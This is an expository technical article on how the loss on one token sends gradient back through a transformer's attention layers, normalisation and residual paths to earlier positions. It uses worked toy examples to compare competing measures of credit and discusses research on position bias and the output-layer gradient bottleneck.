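# How the loss on one token sends gradient to earlier positions and components of a language model

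## What is meant by the credit a loss assigns

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a loss function turns each prediction into a single number, which is lower when the model gave the actual next token a higher probability. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how a slight change to each value inside the network would change that number. These derivatives form the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model's weights.

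A prediction depends on the text before it, so the gradient of its loss flows back to earlier positions and to the components that processed them. Researchers often call this credit assignment. Some positions and components get a large share of the gradient and others almost none. A large share doesn't necessarily mean that a position or component was responsible for the prediction, because "credit" can refer to at least three different quantities, which need not agree.

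### From text to a prediction

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes up one position in the sequence. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" to illustrate an edit that makes a model answer "Paris". If each word counts as one token, this prompt has four positions, though a real tokenizer may split the name into more pieces.

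The model maps each token to a vector, its embedding. From then on each position has its own hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, stacks many blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write block $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

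$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the hidden states of all positions after that block.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several parallel heads, each of which gives every position a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it attends to. An MLP layer is two weight matrices with a nonlinear function in between. Both kinds of layer use the same weights at every position, but an MLP layer works on each position separately. So any information about Messi in the hidden state at "for" came through attention, and any gradient from "for" back to "Messi" must also pass through an attention layer.

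In models that generate text, a causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The hidden state at "Messi" therefore depends only on "Lionel" and "Messi", and would be the same if the text continued with "retired from". The model also predicts the next token at every position: at "Lionel" it predicts the second token, at "Messi" the third, and at "for" the token missing from the prompt. This offset is easy to forget when reading token-level results. In an example from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), a training text contains "President George Washington", and the credit for learning to predict "George" is assigned to "President".

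### The loss on one token and its gradient

At "for", the model multiplies the final hidden state by a decoding matrix to get one score per token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$. The cross-entropy loss for a target token $t$ is $\ell = -\log p[t]$. If the target is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1.

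The derivative of this loss with respect to a token's score is $p[k]$ for every wrong token $k$ and $p[t]-1$ for the target. If the model gives the target "Paris" a probability of 0.02 and "Barcelona" 0.6, their derivatives are −0.98 and 0.6. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Barcelona". Passing these derivatives back through the decoding matrix gives the first vector of the backward pass. Katz and colleagues show that this vector is a weighted sum of token embeddings, in which the target's weight is the largest in magnitude and the only negative one.

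From there on, backpropagation is the chain rule run from output to input. If a vector $x$ affects the loss only through $z = xW$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\, W^\top,$$

so the gradient at a layer's output, together with the layer's weights, is enough to compute the gradient at its input. The algorithm repeats this step layer by layer. Where one value feeds several later computations, the gradients coming back from them add up, and this happens throughout the residual stream. The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output at one position is the error vector, which papers often call the vector-Jacobian product or VJP. One backward pass yields the error vectors of every layer at every position.

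The gradient from the loss at "for" can reach that position and the three before it, but no later ones. It does not reach the earlier three at every depth. In the last block, the MLP outputs at "Lionel", "Messi" and "plays" affect only the predictions made at those positions, which this loss does not include, so their error vectors are exactly zero, as Katz and colleagues point out. The last attention layer, just below that MLP, reads from all four positions, so the gradient can enter the earlier ones from that point down. How much enters depends partly on where the heads attend.

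### Three quantities called credit

The simplest measure is gradient size, the length $\|\delta_i\|$ of the error vector at position $i$. It is the fastest rate at which a small change to the activation there could raise the loss. Because a length is never negative, gradient size does not distinguish an activation that supports "Paris" from one that works against it. Katz and colleagues use this measure to map where in a prompt an edit lands.

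Multiplying the gradient by a value gives a signed score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for locating and changing model behaviour, explain it with a Taylor expansion. If the activation $z_i$ changes by $\Delta$, the loss changes by

$$\ell(z_i+\Delta)-\ell(z_i) \approx \delta_i\cdot\Delta,$$

with an error that grows with the square of the size of $\Delta$. Removing the activation altogether means setting $\Delta=-z_i$, so the estimated change is $-\delta_i\cdot z_i$. One can also take $\Delta$ to be the difference between the activations on two prompts.

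The sign of such a score depends on what one differentiates. With a loss, a positive product $\delta_i\cdot z_i$ means the activation was raising the loss and so working against the target. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a version that differentiates the target's score instead, so a positive product means the activation supported the target.

All positions use the same weight matrix, so its gradient is a sum with one term per position. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for tracing model outputs back to training examples, write each term as an outer product of the layer's input $x_i$ and the error vector $\delta_i$ at its output. Keeping the terms separate makes it possible to assign credit to single tokens. The size of an outer product is the product of the two vectors' lengths, $\|x_i\|\,\|\delta_i\|$, an identity that *Sketching the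 Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) applies to the decoding matrix. A position with a modest error vector can therefore dominate a weight update if its input is large.

A toy calculation shows how far the three can diverge. Let a layer's weight matrix be the identity, so that its output $z_i$ equals its input $x_i$, and let all vectors have two dimensions:

| Position | Error vector $\delta_i$ | Activation $x_i=z_i$ | Gradient size $\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ | Gradient times value $\delta_i\cdot z_i$ | Share of weight gradient $\lVert x_i\rVert\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ |
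|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel | (0.5, 0) | (−6, 8) | 0.5 | −3 | 5 |
| Messi | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| plays | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| for | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

"Messi" ranks first by gradient size, "for" by gradient times value, and "Lionel" by share of the weight gradient. The gradient at "Messi" is large, but the activation there has no component in the gradient's direction, while "Lionel" has a large activation. Barez and colleagues report that in real models, too, different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

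The share of the weight gradient is also the easiest of the three to misread as describing the token itself. The input $x_i$ already contains information from earlier tokens, and $\delta_i$ contains information from the later outputs that the loss scores. If some attention heads gather a clause's content at the comma that ends it, the comma's position could get much of the credit. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that the token with the most influence by this measure may not be the one whose removal would matter most.

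### What a causal effect would be

None of these quantities is defined as a causal effect. To measure a causal effect in the sense Zhang and colleagues use, a researcher replaces an activation with another value, reruns the rest of the model and records how the output changes. The replacement might be zero, an average, or the activation from a different prompt, and the measured effect depends on that choice. A gradient gives the exact effect of an infinitely small change to the activation, but experimenters who remove a head or swap in another prompt's activation make large changes.

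Gradients are used mostly because they take less computation than interventions. Interventions take one forward pass per component, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), whereas backpropagation covers all components in parallel. GPT2-xl, which Katz and colleagues study, has 48 blocks with 25 heads each, so testing every head and every MLP layer separately at the four positions of the Messi prompt would take 4,992 runs.

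The approximation can fail because the model is nonlinear. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) starts from the case where the gradient at a token is zero. The effect of changing the token then comes from the function's curvature and, for moderate changes, grows with the square of the change. A gradient-only score misses this effect.

Redundancy causes trouble too. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. For each of the 20 heads and MLP layers, Ye compared the size of the weight gradient with the accuracy lost when the component's average output replaced its actual one. The rank correlation was 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, and in one sorting run it was −0.18. Part of the explanation seems to be that early components with large gradients stood in for one another. Removing them one at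 a time cost 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on average, and removing them together cost 43.8. (Some of that gap only reflects the number of components removed.)

Ye's result is a good reason not to prune a model by gradient size. It is weaker evidence about credit for a single prediction, because Ye's gradients come from losses over whole batches and the size of a weight gradient does not estimate the effect of removing a component. The signed product $-\delta_i\cdot z_i$ does estimate that effect, so it would have been fairer to test.

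### One loss over many positions, many losses at one position

Ordinary training adds up or averages the losses at all positions. People often confuse how the gradient from the loss at "for" spreads over the four positions with how much gradient "Lionel" receives from the losses at all four.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, keep them apart by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. With $\ell_j$ as the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, the gradient of the summed loss is

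$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j}\ell_j = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j=i$ train a position to make its own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ are the cross-position gradient, in which a later loss acts on earlier computation. Four positions give ten terms, six of them cross-position. The loss at "for" accounts for four of the ten, one for its own position and one for each earlier word. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) groups the same terms by the position they act on. Each position then has one term for its own prediction and another that sums the gradient from all later losses, which reaches it through the vectors that later positions read by attention.

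An idealised untrained model shows how different the answers can be. At the start of training, attention in the model that *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyses is spread evenly over all available positions. With one attention layer and no residual connections, each loss sends back these shares of its gradient:

| Loss on the prediction made at | Lionel | Messi | plays | for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
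| Lionel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Messi | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| plays | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| for | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sum of all four | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

Every prediction in this model draws equally on all the words available to it, so the loss at "for" spreads evenly. When the losses are summed, "Lionel" still has more than eight times the total of "for", only because more losses can reach it. These totals are upper limits, since gradients from different losses are vectors and can partly cancel. Someone who measured only the summed loss might wrongly conclude that predictions depend more on the first word.

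Katz and colleagues compute the loss only on the prediction at the end of each prompt, and they find error vectors close to zero at most of the other positions. In ordinary training, those positions may still get substantial gradient, because each also has its own loss and receives gradient from the losses on later tokens.

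## How an attention layer passes gradient to earlier positions

To reach an earlier word, the gradient from the loss at "for" must pass from the vocabulary scores to the hidden state at "for", and then through at least one attention layer. It can take three routes through that layer. The residual path stays at the same position, the value path runs through the value vectors from other positions, and the score path runs through the attention weights.

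### From the scores to the hidden state

The derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores form the logit error $p-e_t$ ("logit" is the usual name for a score before the softmax), where $e_t$ has a 1 for the target token and a 0 for every other token. Multiplying it by the transposed decoding matrix $W$ gives the gradient at the final hidden state:

$$W^\top(p-e_t) = -(1-p[t])\,w_t+\sum_{k\neq t}p[k]\,w_k,$$

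where $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for token $k$. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the same expression to approximate the gradient at the output of any attention head, counting only the head's direct effect on the scores.

The weights on the wrong tokens add up to $1-p[t]$, so the gradient shrinks as the probability of the right token rises. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.99, its vector gets a weight of −0.01 instead of −0.98, and there is much less gradient to divide among the earlier positions. Gradient sizes from different prompts are therefore hard to compare without rescaling.

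The multiplication also discards most of the logit error. The error has one entry per vocabulary token, often 50,000 or more, while a hidden state may have only a few thousand entries. Any part of the error that is perpendicular to all the columns of $W$ disappears. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured that part in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models on 10,000 web documents. Its length was 95 to 99% of the error's length. Because the lengths of perpendicular vectors add in squares, the surviving part has about 14 to 31% of the original length, which fits the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper also reports. The scores at one position affect no other position's loss, so these figures describe single-token losses, pooled over many positions.

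The surviving gradient is also distorted. In Llama-3.1-70B, the target token's entry keeps its negative sign, but the five to ten largest entries shrink greatly, and tokens the model gave low probability make up a larger share of the gradient's length. Godey and Artzi regard this as noise that slows training. To test this, they trained eight models of about two billion parameters with identical transformer layers but decoding matrices of rank 32 to 4,096, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix can pass on. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss 16 times faster.

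In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) objects that a low-rank decoding matrix also limits what a model can predict. Murugan left the predictions and the decoding matrix's own update intact and reduced only the rank of the gradient sent back. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving the gradient's rank raised the validation loss by 0.06, while halving the decoding matrix's rank raised it by 0.18. The discarded part of the error still helps train the decoding matrix, whose weight gradient is the outer product of the full logit error and the hidden state. When Murugan removed that part from the decoding matrix's update in a smaller model, the loss rose by 0.63.

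The two sides also disagree about a toy language in which each sequence repeats a single symbol. Godey and Artzi found that a transformer failed to learn it with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, although each symbol occurred about 300 times in training. Murugan points out that each sequence repeats its symbol 64 times, so the model saw only about five sequences per symbol.

A later experiment gives more support to the idea that the bottleneck harms training. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second output head that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier one. This gives the gradient another way into the hidden state. When they blocked the gradient from the new head to the layers below, most of the head's benefit disappeared. The head didn't help models that read single bytes, which have no bottleneck because their vocabulary of 257 is smaller than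 the dimension of their hidden state. But blocking the gradient also stops the lower layers from learning to produce what the new head needs. The benefit may come from that learning, so harm from the bottleneck is plausible but unproven.

The dispute is about training and matters less for assigning credit. The gradient at the final hidden state is the exact derivative of the loss with respect to that state. The discarded part describes changes to the scores that no small change to the hidden state could produce. The projection also doesn't favour one earlier position over another, because the gradient they all receive began as this same vector.

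### The three routes

When the gradient arrives at the last attention layer, it is still only at "for". Each attention head computes three vectors from the hidden state at every position: a query, a key and a value. Position $j$ scores an earlier position $i$ (or itself) by comparing its own query with the other's key:

$$s_{ji}=\frac{q_j\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d},\qquad a_{ji}=\frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{k\le j}e^{s_{jk}}},\qquad y_j=\sum_{i\le j}a_{ji}v_i .$$

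Here $d$ is the length of a query vector, the $a_{ji}$ are the attention weights, which add up to 1, and $y_j$ is the head's output. The layer multiplies $y_j$ by an output projection $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $j$. For a layer with one head and no normalisation, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives the derivative of the new hidden state at $j$ with respect to the old one at $i$ as

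$$\frac{\partial h_j^{\text{new}}}{\partial h_i^{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\delta_{ij}I}_{\text{residual path}}+\underbrace{a_{ji}W_VW_O}_{\text{value path}}+\underbrace{\Big(\sum_{k\le j}\frac{\partial a_{jk}}{\partial h_i^{\text{old}}}\,v_k\Big)W_O}_{\text{score path}},$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that computes the values, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise.

The residual path is the identity matrix. It passes the gradient at "for" straight down, unchanged, and takes none of it to other positions.

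For the value path, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output $y_j$. Since $v_i$ enters $y_j$ with weight $a_{ji}$, the gradient comes back with the same weight. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, write the total as

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial v_i}=\sum_{j\ge i}a_{ji}\,g_j .$$

In the last attention layer, the loss at "for" leaves only one term in this sum, the one with $j$ at "for". The value gradients at "Lionel", "Messi" and "plays" therefore point in the same direction, with lengths proportional to the attention weights. So for one head in that layer, a map of value gradients contains no more information about positions than a map of attention. When losses are summed across positions, every later position adds a term, and a token that many of them attend to can become a gradient sink, where gradients are much larger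 than at nearby positions.

The score path is harder to follow, because changing one score changes every weight. Raising $s_{ji}$ increases $a_{ji}$ at the expense of the other weights, which pulls the head's output towards $v_i$:

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial s_{ji}}=a_{ji}(v_i-y_j),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_{ji}}=a_{ji}\;g_j\cdot(v_i-y_j).$$

The gradient on an attention score depends on how the value at that position differs from the attention-weighted average of the values. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) define $b_{ji}=g_j\cdot v_i$ and write the score gradient as $a_{ji}$ times the difference between $b_{ji}$ and its attention-weighted average. A training step lowers the scores of positions whose $b_{ji}$ is above the average and raises those below it. They derive this for a single head with losses summed over all positions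 and no causal mask, but the formula involves only one position's scores, so it also holds for a single-token loss.

The score gradients of one position always add up to zero because the differences are measured from an average. This is consistent with the softmax, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. So if raising the score for "Messi" would lower the loss, raising the score for at least one other position would increase it.

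From the scores, the gradient passes to the queries and keys:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial q_j}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i\le j}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_{ji}}\,k_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial k_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j\ge i}\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_{ji}}\,q_j .$$

A key can get gradient from any later position because it can affect the attention scores computed there, while a query gets gradient only from its own position because it affects only the scores at that position. In the last attention layer, the loss at "for" therefore sends gradient to the key and value at "Messi" but not to the query there. The query at "Messi" gets gradient from this loss only in earlier layers, once a later layer has passed gradient back to that position. The query at the first position never gets any gradient, as Chen and colleagues show, because that position can attend only to itself,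 so its attention weight is always 1.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a head at the third position gives attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three available positions, whose values are the single numbers 0, 2 and 5. The head's output is then 0.9. Let the upstream gradient be −1, so a larger output would reduce the loss.

| Position | Attention weight | Value | Value gradient | Value times gradient | Score gradient | Change in loss if masked |
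|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.63 | −2.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.22 | +0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.41 | +0.46 |

Ranking the positions by the size of the value gradient gives the order 1, 2, 3. Ranking them by value times gradient gives 3, 2, 1, and ranking them by the size of the score gradient gives 1, 3, 2.

Each of these orders is correct for a different change. The value gradient gives the effect of adding the same small amount to any one of the values. Value times gradient gives the effect of setting a value to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed. Setting the value at position 3 to zero would lower the output by 0.5, which would raise the loss by 0.5 if the upstream gradient stayed at −1.

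The last column shows a more drastic change, masking a position so that the head can no longer attend to it and the remaining weights grow to sum to 1 again. Masking position 1 has the largest effect. Its value is zero, so it adds nothing to the output, but it takes up 70% of the attention, and masking it would raise the output from 0.9 to 3.0. The score gradient ranks the positions correctly here because, with a constant upstream gradient, masking position $i$ changes the loss by exactly $-\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_{ji}}/(1-a_{ji})$.

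### When the score path carries almost nothing

Because of the division by $1-a_{ji}$, the score gradient becomes a misleading measure of a position's importance when $a_{ji}$ is close to 1. If the weights in the example change to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output drops to 0.07 and the score gradients shrink to about +0.07, −0.02 and −0.05. Masking position 1 would now lower the loss by 3.43, compared with 2.10 earlier, even though its score gradient is about nine times smaller.

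The cause is saturation. When one attention weight is close to 1, a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights. *Echo* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its attention on one position, the derivative of its output with respect to the query is exactly zero. Methods such as attribution patching, which use the gradient to estimate the effect of a large change in the scores, can therefore be very inaccurate. The value path doesn't have this problem. In the example, the value gradient at position 1 grows in magnitude from −0.7 to −0.98 because the head now puts nearly all its attention there.

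When a head gives a token an attention weight near zero, the token gets almost no gradient through that head, even if it contains exactly what the prediction needs. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) points out that the softmax derivatives vanish for such tokens even when no single weight dominates. The value gradient is also close to zero because it is proportional to the same weight.

The score path can also fail when attention is spread out. If all the values that a head reads are identical, moving attention among them doesn't change the output, so the score gradient is exactly zero, as *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) shows in an analysis of very deep diffusion transformers. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) extends this to values that are merely similar. Suppose a text mentions "Messi" twice and the head gets nearly the same value from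 both mentions. If the score of one mention falls, attention shifts to the other and the output stays almost the same. The gradient with respect to either attention weight may still be large, because that derivative holds the other weights fixed. This gradient is removed only in the backward step through the softmax.

Before training, the score path contributes little gradient. Queries and keys are random at that stage, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* shows that the score path's contribution shrinks relative to the value path's as the query and key vectors get longer. Analyses of untrained models can therefore ignore the score path, but this isn't safe once a model has learned where to attend.

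### Normalisation and the scale of activations

The equations so far leave out normalisation. In most current language models, each attention and MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream instead of the stream itself. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a hidden state $x$ by the root mean square $r$ of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues derive its exact derivative. If $\tilde x$ is the normalised copy and $n$ the number of entries, the gradient on the way back is

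$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x}=\frac1r\Big(I-\frac{xx^\top}{n r^2}\Big)\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\tilde x}\Big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Because of the factor $1/r$, a larger hidden state receives a smaller gradient. If one position's hidden state is 50 times another's, and both positions get the same gradient at their normalised copies, the larger hidden state receives a gradient 50 times smaller. A comparison of gradient sizes across positions therefore depends on whether one measures before or after the normalisation. Neither choice is more correct, but the same change is a smaller relative change in a larger hidden state.

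The bracket removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$. Making a hidden state longer without changing its direction leaves the normalised copy unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so the loss can't depend on that change. Just below the last attention layer, the hidden state at "Messi" can affect the loss at "for" only through its normalised copy. Its gradient is therefore perpendicular to the hidden state, and gradient times value is essentially zero however much the prediction depends on "Messi". Applying the measure to the normalised copy avoids this problem, as does multiplying the gradient by the difference between two prompts' activations.

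The residual path bypasses the normalisation, so the gradient along it keeps its size. Chen and colleagues compared the length of the residual-stream gradient before and after adding an attention layer's contribution. The ratio was close to 1 in most layers of the 0.1-billion and 1-billion-parameter models they trained, which suggests that the residual path carries much of the gradient from one layer to the next. But they summed the gradients over whole batches. With only the loss at "for", all the gradient that "Messi" gets from the last attention layer comes through the values and keys.

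### How the routes multiply

A deep model repeats this choice of routes at every layer. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ stand for everything that two successive attention layers add to the identity, the chain rule multiplies their derivatives:

$$(I+B_2)(I+B_1)=I+B_2+B_1+B_2B_1 .$$

The gradient is a sum over paths, each of which takes either the residual connection or attention at every attention layer. With 24 attention layers, this gives $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million. Each attention step splits further by head, by position, and by whether the gradient flows through the values or the scores. MLP layers add more branches.

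*Lost in the Middle at Birth* adds up these paths for an untrained model with uniform attention. Let $M$ be the matrix of attention weights, and let each layer give a share $\alpha$ to the value path and $1-\alpha$ to the residual path. After $H$ layers, the share of the gradient that goes from one position to another is the corresponding entry of

$$\big((1-\alpha)I+\alpha M\big)^H=\sum_{r=0}^{H}\binom Hr\,\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}M^r .$$

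Here $r$ is the number of layers in which a path goes through attention. For the loss at "for", with two layers and $\alpha=1/2$, the shares are:

| Paths | Lionel | Messi | plays | for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual path in both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Attention in one of the two layers | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Attention in both layers | 0.130 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |

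The differences among the three earlier words come entirely from the paths with two attention steps. A two-step path from "for" to "Messi" can pass through "Messi", "plays" or "for" in between. A path to "plays" has two possible stops, and one to "Lionel" has four. Below the top layer, the value gradient therefore has several terms even when the loss is on a single token.

In a trained model, the paths carry gradient vectors, and each head multiplies these vectors by different matrices. The vectors that reach "Messi" along two paths may point in opposite directions and cancel, so a position with many strong paths can still receive a small gradient.

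## Which positions receive the gradient in a deep model

The position profile describes how gradient size varies across the input positions for a prediction made at the last position. In trained language models it is often U-shaped, with larger gradients at both ends of the text than in the middle. Untrained models already have a version of this shape, and a calculation that assumes uniform attention shows where it comes from.

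### A profile from averaging alone

The calculation uses the untrained model from *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, which spreads attention evenly and leaves out the MLP layers. Row $i$ of its attention matrix $M$ has $1/i$ in the first $i$ columns and zeros in the rest. The position profile after $H$ layers is the last row of $((1-\alpha)I+\alpha M)^H$.

In a model with uniform attention and no residual connections, the loss at "for" in "Lionel Messi plays for" sends a quarter of its gradient to each word through one attention layer. A second layer divides each quarter evenly among that word and the words before it. "Lionel" has no earlier words, so it keeps its whole quarter. It also gets half of the quarter at "Messi", a third of the one at "plays" and a quarter of the one at "for", which adds up to 25/48, or 0.521. "Messi" ends up with 0.271, "plays" with 0.146 and "for" with 0.063.

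Residual connections with $\alpha=1/2$ change the shares to 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391, the same totals found earlier by adding up paths. In each layer, "for" keeps half of its gradient through the residual path and another eighth by attending to itself, so after two layers it has $(5/8)^2=0.391$. Residual connections keep more of the gradient near the end of the text, which counteracts the causal mask's bias toward the beginning.

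For long texts, let $x$ be a position's place as a fraction of the length, with the last token at $x=1$. The profile then approaches the density

$$\rho_H(x)=(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom Hr\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln\frac1x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!},$$

where $\delta(1-x)$ is an infinitely narrow spike at the last token and $r$ again counts the attention steps in a path. Paths with one attention step spread their gradient evenly. Each further step can only move gradient towards the beginning, which is why higher powers of the logarithm appear.

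With residual connections, the middle of the context receives little gradient, but far more than the paper's description of a "factorial dead zone" implies. The paper puts the middle's influence at the order of $1/(H-1)!$, which is true only without residual connections, when every path has to take $H$ attention steps. For 24 layers without residual connections, the density halfway through the text is about $10^{-26}$. With residual connections and $\alpha=1/2$, it is about $10^{-4}$, because paths with only three to five attention steps can reach the middle.

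The peak at the end also depends on computing the loss on only one token. Adding up the two-layer profiles for the losses at all four positions gives totals of at most 2.01 for "Lionel", 0.99 for "Messi", 0.61 for "plays" and 0.39 for "for". The last position now has the least, as in the one-layer version. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) treats a more general model with a loss averaged over all positions. It shows that residual connections can carry a concentration of gradient at the end of the text back to the input, but don't create that concentration. With a single-token loss, the gradient is concentrated at the end from the start of the backward pass.

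### Collapse onto the first token

In the two-layer example without residual connections, more than half of the gradient already goes to "Lionel". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this trend continues in any causal network made only of attention layers, provided its weights stay within certain bounds. They multiply the attention matrices of all layers together and call the result the share of context that each position gets from each earlier one. After $t+1$ layers, the share of the token at position $j>1$ is at most

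$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t,$$

with $C$ below 1. As depth grows, this goes to zero and the first token's share goes to 1.

The number $\varepsilon$ is the smallest attention weight that the bounds allow. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every layer moves at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the gradient at the other positions to the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so none of that gradient moves back to later positions. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows this collapse onto the first token but doesn't stop it.

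Trained models don't behave like this, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the discrepancy to the missing residual connections. They give layer $t$ the matrix

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)},$$

where $A^{(t)}$ is the attention matrix and $\lambda_t$ the relative strength of the attention update, which can differ between layers. Under similar bounds, the profile collapses onto the first token in the limit of infinite depth if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is infinite. If the sum is finite, later positions keep some of their share.

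It follows that residual connections alone do not prevent collapse. In the uniform-attention model, $\lambda_t$ equals $\alpha$ in every layer, so the sum grows without limit as one adds layers. The four-word prompt shows how quickly this matters:

| Layers | $\alpha$ | Total mixing (layers × $\alpha$) | Lionel | Messi | plays | for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
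| 8 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.793 | 0.136 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 1/2 | 12 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 1/24 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.126 | 0.467 |

The profile depends far more on the total amount of mixing than on the number of layers. With 24 layers and $\alpha=1/2$, it collapses despite the residual connections, but when each of the 24 layers mixes much less, it looks almost the same as with two layers.

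The two theorems don't contradict each other, since Wu and colleagues consider the case where $\lambda_t=1$ throughout. Neither is about gradients in real models, because real models have a fixed number of layers and the products of attention matrices leave out the value and output matrices.

Position encodings also affect which positions receive the gradient. Some models use ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For attention-only networks with such a penalty of slope $m$, Wu and colleagues find that at depth $t$ the share of a token $x$ positions back is, up to constant factors, $\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-xm}$. The exponential favours nearby tokens, while the binomial coefficient counts the paths to each token, which increase with distance. The share peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$. With a slope of 0.1, each extra layer moves the peak about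 9.5 tokens further back, so at moderate depth it could fall in the middle of a long text.

Learned attention can produce a peak in the middle even in a model with residual connections. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct an example with three positions, where the last gives 98% of its attention to the middle one, which gives 99% to itself. With a total mixing of 2, spread over very many layers, the shares of the first, middle and last positions are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. Huan and Yuan likewise conclude that neither causal masking nor residual connections guarantees a U-shape, and they prove one only under extra conditions on the gradient. The U-shape is therefore "a structural inevitability", as *Lost in the Middle at Birth* calls it, at most in models whose attention is still close to uniform. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained models have it.

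### One model before and after training

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* tests its formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, using texts of 2,048 tokens. With random weights, the measured gradient profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one. This correlation gives only limited support for the formula, because any curve that falls steadily and jumps at the last token would have done about as well. The Wasserstein distance between the two profiles, which is the average distance gradient would have to move along the text to turn one into the other, was 0.02. This measure also tests the size of each position's share.

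Removing RoPE, the model's position encoding, barely changed the untrained profile. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, but random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them can't favour any distance. Untrained GPT-2 models had the same U-shape, although they encode position by adding a vector to each token's embedding.

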